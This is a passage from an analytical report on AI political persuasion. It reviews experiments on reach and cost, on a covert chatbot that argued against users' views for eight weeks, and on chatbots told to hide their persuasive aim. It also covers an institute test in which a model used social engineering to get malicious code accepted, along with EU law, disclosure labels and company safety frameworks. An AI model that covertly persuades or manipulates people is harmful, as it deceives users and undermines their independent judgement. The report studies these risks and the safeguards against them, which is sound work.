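Almost all the experiments described so far paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, so the persuader never had to win their attention. In ordinary life, people can delete a campaign's text unread, or use a chatbot every day for months without mentioning politics. AI may therefore have much less influence outside experiments, even if its arguments are just as good.

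### Reach, time and effect

How much a persuader changes public opinion depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves each of them, and how long the change lasts. Leaving duration aside:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

Suppose a campaign wants to influence a town of 100,000 people. It could invite everyone to chat with a persuasive AI, which few will do, or send everyone a short message, which more will read.

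| | People reached | Effect on each, in points | Average shift in the town, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 2,000 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Short message | 20,000 | 2 | 0.40 |

A conversation is more than four times as persuasive as a message here, but the messages have more than twice the total effect.

The real difference in persuasiveness may be smaller. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message. By that estimate, the message would have the same total effect if it reached about 1.4 times as many people. A month later, the two effects were so similar that lasting influence would depend almost entirely on how many people each one reached.

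Persuading people with facts also takes time. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost 4.2 points when it had to write short messages at human speed. Campaign texts are also short, and people read them between other tasks, so a campaign's bot may lose much of the advantage AI has in experiments.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

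The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are a change in the share of people on one side, unlike the 9.4 points in the levers study.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.12 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow it. Even the top of that interval is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

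The interpretation of the small effect depends on how often the policy came up. The average includes everyone with the covert chatbot, whether or not they mentioned the policy. If one user in ten discussed it and those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would be 0.034. Covert arguments would then be nearly as persuasive as open ones, and almost all of the difference would be because the policy rarely came up. If every user discussed the policy, the covert arguments had little effect. Comparing people who raised the policy with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one would help to separate these explanations.

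A covert persuader's arguments may be weaker. If it answered a question about a tax return with 20 facts about tax policy, its aim would be obvious. Some of its arguments may also have come weeks before the final survey, and in the levers study, more than half of a conversation's effect had faded after a month.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for policies that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but less so for subjects on which they already ask for help. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied covert commercial influence by having 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot. Because participants were already looking for a book,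 a chatbot promoting one didn't have to introduce the subject.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign can't secretly modify ChatGPT, so it has to get voters to talk to a chatbot of its own. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included this step when they estimated what AI persuasion would cost. They followed the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance.

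Chen and colleagues first ran two survey experiments to measure acceptance. In the first, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Claude moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.349. After five weeks, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. In the second experiment, on three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

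The researchers then simulated a campaign, including the cost of reaching people, and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They still thought chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time, because a campaign can expand its advertising much more easily than it can find more people willing to chat.

The cost per persuaded voter is roughly the cost of getting one person into a conversation divided by the chance that the conversation persuades them. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. If a conversation persuades 13% of people and it costs $7 to get someone to talk, each persuaded voter costs about $54. Halving the recruitment cost would save as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness.

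The estimate is probably out of date about how persuasive chatbots are. The chatbots in these experiments wrote a median of 258 to 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the unconstrained AI averaged per message against the debaters. Some newer models write several times as much, and Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that leading models did outperform campaign advertisements. But better arguments can't persuade people who never start a conversation.

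In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns tested whether voters would talk to AI chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

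虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports an even lower figure, with 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) willing to chat with an AI about politics.

People may also resent being approached. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue. In some versions, a human campaigner or an AI chatbot tried to change their opinion and adapted its arguments to what they said. The researchers report that people judged the contact less favourably when it was meant to persuade them, and also when it used AI. Because the contacts were imagined, the results don't show how many people would refuse to talk.

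Low reply rates can make open persuasion less effective overall than covert persuasion. If 1.7% of people agree to an open conversation that raises their support by 21 points, support in the whole target group rises by 0.36 points. A covert chatbot that raises support by 1 point among all its users would have almost three times the total effect, so a very small effect per person doesn't by itself make the covert method harmless. However, the estimate of 1 point is too uncertain to rely on, and only a company that controls a popular chatbot could use this method.

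### Whether personal data matter more here

In the levers study, personal data made a conversation about 5% more persuasive. A campaign would gain as much by raising the share of people who agree to talk from 2% to 2.1%. If personal data helped raise that share to 3%, total influence would grow by half. The data could therefore be much more useful for starting conversations than for choosing arguments.

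A text that opens with a voter's worry about the local hospital may get more replies than one with a standard greeting. Experiments on tailoring can't confirm this if they pay people to read whichever message they receive. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaign bots already hold personalized conversations and collect what voters say for use in later messages. Some people in the political texting business expect AI to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. A campaign could settle part of the question by randomly assigning voters to receive a tailored or generic opening and comparing the reply rates.

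Second, a campaign could use its records to invite the people most likely to respond, but they may not be the easiest to persuade. A party's keenest supporters, for example, may enjoy talking to its chatbot but already agree with its position almost completely.

Third, a chatbot that remembers its users might gain more of their trust over weeks or months. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied part of this process in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship.

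The researchers compared three versions of the model. One kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Personalization did affect how people shared information and their attitudes to seeking advice.

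The study suggests that people can come to trust a chatbot through regular use, even if it stores nothing about them. If that trust makes later arguments more convincing, a generic chatbot would also become more persuasive with use. The study didn't test deliberate persuasion, since the model had no opinion to promote and people had come for advice.

The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller but useful gain in trust. That threshold is almost as large as the 0.36 difference from the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. Because they paid participants and excluded anyone who missed a session, the results can't show whether memory makes people return to a chatbot more often, which may be its main value to a persuader. Five days is also short compared with the months or years that people may use the same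 chatbot. The researchers cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats didn't make a chatbot more appealing but led people to see it more as a friend than a tool.

### What ChatGPT's memory does to political answers

A chatbot with a memory may personalize political information even when nobody has told it to persuade. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined this by auditing 160 American users' own ChatGPT accounts in five states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterms.

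Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without being told which had used memory.

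ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline. Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

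The audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. A slant towards the user's own party seems more likely to reinforce an opinion than reverse it. The comparison may understate personalization, because a model can often see a user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. The researchers describe their analysis as preliminary.

These users asked the questions in their own accounts only because the researchers arranged it, but many Americans ask such questions unprompted. CITP cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election-related information, depending on how the survey asked. Even 8% is several times the reply rate to the campaign's texts. A company that wanted to influence voters through its own chatbot would already have their attention, at least during an election.

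### Why large effects are hard to find outside experiments

Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms and found none, although such effects might be expected by now if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but did badly. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by Republican advertising would have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

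Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs strongly, and read long, coherent arguments from a source they trust by default. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon considers persuasiveness the "easy" part, getting someone's attention difficult, and changing a view they already hold harder still.

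The election results are weak evidence for this explanation. An AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message, so we can learn little from its success or failure about conversations full of facts. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Even if a party's chatbots worked as well as they do in experiments, a 9-point effect on the 1.7% who reply would move average opinion by only 0.15 points, which is too small to detect given a polling error of four points.

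Failed foreign influence operations offer more direct support. Tadepalli reports that in OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely an operation spreads. Many operations could generate text easily but had no audience, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. However, that report dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert humans, and a successful covert operation is less likely to be discovered.

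The alternative explanation is that use and measurement lag behind what AI can do. The contest with debaters and canvassers appeared only five months before the midterms, when campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the persuasion researcher David Rand accepts that it is hard to get people to engage, but says that chatbots will almost certainly become a more important part of campaigning.

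The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes real cases of AI being used to influence people. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and extremist groups have used it to recruit. In one of the institute's tests, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, meaning psychological manipulation, to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

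Reach matters much less when an attacker needs to persuade only one person, such as a maintainer or a hiring manager, because the attacker can spend weeks getting that person's attention. Detailed personal information could also be more useful against a single target than across an electorate, though experiments on mass opinion can't measure how much more.

The two explanations are compatible, and the eight-week experiment supports part of each. People who had used an ordinary chatbot for weeks still changed their views substantially after one open conversation, so brief contact with an unfamiliar machine doesn't fully explain the large effects in survey experiments. But the covert chatbot had very little effect when users had to raise the subject first. At present, lack of exposure seems to explain the missing effects better than lack of persuasive power.

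Measuring the total effect of a real campaign would be difficult. Researchers could randomly choose which voters to invite to chat, then survey everyone, including those who ignored the invitation. Assuming the same 20-point standard deviation as in the earlier examples, they would need about 280,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.15-point shift.

A cheaper design would randomize only the people who reply, giving half of them a persuasive conversation and half a neutral one. About 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a 9-point effect. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text about 9,400 voters to get those 160 replies, and more if some people refused to take the final survey. Multiplying the effect by the reply rate would then estimate the effect across all the voters texted.

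## What limits on personal data and targeting can achieve

If tailoring adds little to a conversation's persuasive effect, a law that stops persuaders from using personal data should leave most of AI's influence in place. How much remains depends on what the persuader was using the data for.

### The effect that remains without tailoring

In the levers study, conversations with AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Personal data added about 0.43 points, as the experiments on tailoring showed. If a law removed that gain and changed nothing else:

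share of the effect left = (9.4 − 0.43) / 9.4 = 95%

The interval for the gain from personalization, 0.22 to 0.64 points, implies that conversations without personal data would keep 93% to 98% of the persuasive effect. The estimate is also 95% if we calculate it from the 8.5-point effect of conversations without personal data. A campaign that lost its data could more than make up for the loss by telling its model to use facts and evidence, which added 2.29 points.

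This estimate is for political attitudes after one conversation, and tailoring may matter more in other settings. In the video experiments by Tappin and his colleagues, choosing each viewer's advertisement by one trait was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Without that targeting, as little as 59% of the effect (1 / 1.7) could remain.

The estimate also applies only to the personal data the researchers tested: people's opinions, their reasons for holding them and their demographics. The models had no browsing histories, personality scores or months of stored chats. They could still ask people questions and respond to the answers, and a limit on stored data would not prevent that.

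Finally, the calculation assumes that the persuader reaches the same people with or without personal data. If the data raised the share of voters who agree to chat from 2% to 3%, as in the earlier example, a campaign without it would have only (2% × 8.97) / (3% × 9.4), or 64%, of the total influence of a campaign with it.

### What European law restricts

Several European Union laws limit the use of personal data for persuasion. The table shows how each would apply to a chatbot that gives everyone the same one-sided argument.

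| Law | What it restricts | Does it restrict the generic chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Use of personal data to target online political advertisements | It may require a label, but doesn't limit the argument |
| Digital Services Act | Advertisements on online platforms that rely on profiling with sensitive data | The advertising ban doesn't, but very large services must also assess and reduce risks to elections |
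| General Data Protection Regulation | Collection and use of personal data, including profiling | Only in how it handles what users type |
| AI Act, manipulation bans | Manipulative, deceptive or exploitative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | Only if it uses such techniques and significant harm is likely |

**Political advertising.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers messages from parties, candidates and campaign groups, as well as other messages "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. An online campaign can use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement only if three conditions hold:

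- The organization using the data collected them from the person directly.
- The person gave explicit consent for political advertising in particular.
- The campaign does no profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnicity.

The last condition also covers guesses. A campaign that classifies someone as a conservative from the websites they visit is profiling with sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong. The regulation also bans targeting people who are known to be at least a year below voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select who gets which message.

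These conditions would rule out much of the targeting that researchers have tested. Of the ten attributes that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4, a campaign could not use party, ideology, religion or ethnicity to target voters, and it would need consent to use age, gender, education, occupation or location. Party was also one of the traits that worked well in the video experiments.

But the regulation explicitly does not cover the content of advertisements. If a party paid a company to run a chatbot that made the same case to everyone, the chatbot would probably count as political advertising and need a label naming its sponsor, but its argument could be as one-sided as the party liked. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people, or to exclude them. It is unclear whether adapting a chatbot's replies to what voters type fits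 that definition.

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and from showing children advertisements based on any profiling. This ban does not limit what a chatbot can argue in its ordinary answers, because those are not advertisements.

Other parts of the DSA may be more relevant. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated this way and that OpenAI has four months to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess the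 risks of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, take steps to reduce them, and undergo independent audits.

OpenAI must assess risks, including harm to elections, whether or not they involve personal data. These duties could therefore cover a chatbot that slants its answers the same way for everyone. But they don't ban one-sided arguments, and they may not apply to arguments that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

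The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, not only in advertising. Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, must be open about how they use it, and should use no more than necessary. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that Meta needed users' consent to personalize ads with the extensive data it had collected about them outside its own service.

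If someone tells a chatbot how they vote, the GDPR restricts the company's ability to store that remark and use it in a later argument, but it doesn't restrict how persuasive the chatbot can be without that information.

The AI Act comes closest to restricting the argument itself. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

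The first proposal for the EU AI Act had a narrower ban, which covered subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament sought to extend it to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to unintended harmful effects.

The ban doesn't depend on personal data, so it can apply to a generic message. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) exclude "lawful persuasion", which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. A chatbot that openly argues for a higher pension age with accurate facts would probably count as lawful persuasion, even if it presented only one side.

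A covert persuader, like the chatbot in the eight-week experiment, fits the European Commission's description of manipulation better. But the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely, and the main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A changed opinion about an economic policy isn't clearly any of these.

A chatbot that invents statistics to mislead people may be using a deceptive technique. The Commission is more lenient about accidental errors if the company has warned users and taken precautions, unless it intends or deploys the system for sensitive uses such as elections. Even deliberate lies about a policy would be banned only if they were likely to cause significant harm.

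The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both manipulation bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

### Warning people that an advertisement is targeted

The political advertising regulation also requires targeted advertisements to be labeled as such. People may value this information, but it doesn't seem to protect them much from persuasion.

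Simchon and colleagues had suggested that software could warn people when an advertisement matched their personality suspiciously well. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in three studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience and showed each person 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Ten matched the person's level of openness and five did not. A pop-up warning covered five randomly chosen matching advertisements until the person closed it.

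The first study's pop-up explained microtargeting and its dangers. For the second, the researchers shortened the warning, moved the explanation to the instructions, and told people that a browser extension had detected the match. The third repeated this design with people who had not taken part in the team's earlier research. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was from 1 to 5.

| Study | People | Advantage of targeted advertisements, in points (95% interval) | Change with a warning, in points (95% interval) |
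|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 0.215 (0.061 to 0.369) | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) |
| Second | 432 | 0.149 (0.011 to 0.287) | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) |
| Third | 669 | 0.171 (0.014 to 0.328) | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

The warning did not remove the advantage in any of the studies. Carrella and colleagues also conclude that it made no practical difference, because its effect was within 0.126 points of zero. But 0.126 points is about 85% of the targeting advantage in the second study, so a warning could remove a substantial part of the advantage and still meet this standard for no practical difference. A rough pooling of the three studies suggests that the warning lowered ratings by about 0.04 points, or a quarter of the advantage.

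The advantage may be exaggerated because these studies, like much of the earlier work on personality, relied on ratings and had no generic message for comparison.

Some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the researchers had measured their personality in a survey, which may have bothered them less than secret profiling would. The researchers suggest that warnings might still make people less likely to click on or share an advertisement, but they did not test this.

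### Reasons to limit personal data anyway

Personal data can cause harm without making an argument more persuasive. Evidence supports some reasons for limiting the use of personal data, while others rest mainly on principle.

Some evidence suggests that it matters whom a campaign reaches. Aggarwal, for example, estimates opposite effects on turnout among people who leaned towards Biden and people who leaned towards Trump. Carrella and colleagues mention an allegation that the Trump campaign used targeting to lower turnout in 2016 by showing African-American voters some of Hillary Clinton's past remarks. Limits on targeting would make this tactic harder even if everyone who saw the advertisement saw the same text.

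The privacy risk is also well documented. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies which found that personal data can reliably reveal many traits, including sexual orientation, so people may lose control of facts they never chose to share. In surveys, most people disapprove of political microtargeting, though they object less to personalized services than to the data collection those services require.

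There is less evidence on vulnerable people. Facebook had technology that could identify teenagers who felt "worthless", although it apparently never offered this to advertisers. This shows that a company can find vulnerable people, but not how easily it could influence them. The experiments on tailoring can't rule out serious harm to a small group, since an average gain of 0.43 points could come from one person in 100 moving by 43 points.

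Fraud can depend on personal data much more than political persuasion does. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to deceive someone. The fraudster has to know who the relative is, so a generic version would hardly work. Criminals will ignore consent rules, but they will find less to steal or buy if companies store less data.

The case against discrimination rests more on principle. If a campaign shows information about how to vote only to some ethnic groups, it treats the others unfairly whether or not anyone changes their mind. The same applies to a lender that uses data on poverty to find desperate customers for a harmful loan. Research is needed to show how often such things happen, but they are unfair even if they are rare.

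Contradictory promises are also objectionable in principle. A party could promise farmers higher subsidies and tell city voters that it will cut those subsidies. Because each group sees only its own message, opponents can't challenge the promises and voters can't compare them. This undermines public debate even if the tailored promises win no more votes than a single honest one would.

Limits on stored data would only partly solve the problem, because a chatbot could ask each voter what they want and then promise it. A public record of what campaign chatbots tell people would address the problem more directly, but it would have to protect the privacy of voters who describe their views.

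Limits on targeting also have drawbacks. The European Union recognizes in its regulation that targeting can help campaigns reach and inform citizens. Unlike a rich party, a small party with little money can't afford to send its message to everyone, so it may depend on finding the few people who care about its main issue.

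## Safeguards aimed at the argument itself

A chatbot with no prior information about its users can still move their opinions by eight or nine points in one conversation. Safeguards against this kind of persuasion have to change what people know about the chatbot, what it will argue, how much it can write, or what else people hear.

### Labels that identify the machine

The European Union has already adopted the simplest of these safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. One hope is that people will think more critically about a text if they know a machine wrote it.

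Labels don't seem to make people harder to persuade. The American experiment with AI and human-expert labels, mentioned earlier, comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues. AI-written messages about public policies moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

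Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes two experiments. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In the other, people liked vaccine messages less if they came from an AI instead of a health authority. Both results concern how people judged messages and their sources, and those judgements can change without any change in opinion.

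In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked for two to six turns with a version of GPT-5.6 that used the information prompt from the levers study. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers chose mainly because AI had been persuasive on them before. All participants used the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about it.

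| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjustment, the label changed the shift by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about two of the 12.6 points.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one.

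Labels are easy to add and are still useful where people may be wrong about who is speaking. For example, a label would have shown Reddit users that the University of Zurich's accounts were bots. But someone running a covert campaign can leave the label off.

### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

Before the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw a card stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and would not reveal this aim during the conversation. The card also included the position the chatbot would argue for and a quote from its actual instructions. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat.

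This disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points (interval 4.40 to 9.26), or about half, compared with the label alone. The estimated reduction was similar across issues where the chatbot was more or less persuasive.

The researchers explain the difference with the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research which holds that people resist persuasion more when they recognize the attempt. Someone can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing that it is arguing for one side, and if they think it is neutral, they have little reason to look for what it left out.

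Participants' answers fit this explanation. On seven-point scales, people who saw the chatbot's aim reported 0.49 points more arguing back in their heads and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative. They were not clearly angrier. However, they answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so the results can't show that arguing back caused the resistance. Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to seem easily led. A later survey, or a measure of behaviour such as signing a petition, would help rule this out.

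The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked. People may have become wary because they learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. If so, a notice saying only "this chatbot supports the policy" would have less effect.

People who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The same reaction would affect a health ministry with an honest message, and it gives dishonest campaigns a reason to describe their aims vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They also expect disclosure to have less effect as people get used to the notices.

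### Warning people about AI in general

A general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand showed people a short text just before they discussed politics with an AI. The text explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

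The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some people also learned which side it would argue for.

| Experiment | Warning | Change in persuasion, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, 1,992 people | General | −1.81 (−2.89 to −0.74) |
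| Fifteen questions, 1,216 people | General | −3.23 (−6.51 to 0.04) |
| Fifteen questions, 1,216 people | General, plus the AI's side | −3.50 (−6.93 to −0.06) |

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The interval understates the uncertainty, because the percentage depends partly on the method of calculation. When they pooled the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.06 points. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so that is a reduction of about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

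Orchinik and Rand found that telling people which side the AI was on made no clear difference beyond the general warning (P = 0.86). So in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a reminder that chatbots can have an agenda might have worked almost as well as showing the instructions. But Orchinik and Rand had only about 400 people in each group, too few to settle the question.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. The estimated change was −0.83 points on a 100-point scale (interval from −2.35 to 0.69), so the warnings don't seem to make people reject AI altogether.

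Schools, news organizations and browsers could all give such warnings without help from AI companies. But these experiments tested only warnings read moments before a conversation, which are much easier to apply than a lesson from last year. The results don't yet show that literacy training provides lasting protection.

### What OpenAI and Google test for

AI companies could measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it and add safeguards if it is too persuasive. OpenAI used to do something like this under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company dropped the category in April 2025. A month earlier, it had released the GPT-4o update that later proved 3.5 points more persuasive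 than its predecessor in the levers study.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Small shifts in opinion that partly fade within a month fit the last criterion poorly. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

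The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, prompted by cybersecurity problems. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the Astra model.

Persuasion has partly returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets AI laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 28 May 2026). It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, as one of four major risks. The framework sets three risk tiers, with examples, for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

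This argument is reasonable because the harm depends on who uses a model and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't measure either. But monitoring that identifies a suspicious campaign may not show how much its messages change minds. A company that has measured its models' persuasiveness would also know which ones to watch most closely.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. That version was still the newest on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The definition doesn't mention personal data, so a model that persuades with generic arguments could meet it. But it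 doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial, and Google calls the threshold exploratory.

Google recommends protecting models that reach its manipulation threshold against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but reserves stronger measures for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Those defences presumably include labels, warnings and education, so the weak evidence for them is relevant to this reasoning too.

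Google also tests for manipulation. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on it that includes independent external testing. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes two measures Google DeepMind uses. "Propensity" is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, and "efficacy" is whether it changes minds. A model that persuades with a long list of one-sided facts could score low on propensity, so efficacy matters more for the kind of persuasion that most experiments have found.

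Models also need testing after they change. Google checks for new capabilities after each round of post-training, using measures such as model size and general benchmark results. This check could miss a model that has become more persuasive but is otherwise unchanged, because general benchmarks don't measure whether people change their minds. Google may also run small versions of its risk tests at this stage, but it doesn't commit to doing so every time.

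A direct check would be cheap for a large company. If final opinions again have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 510 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as GPT-4o's. Covering enough subjects would be harder, since King reports that success at manipulating people on one subject didn't predict success on another.

### Refusals and models that anyone can download

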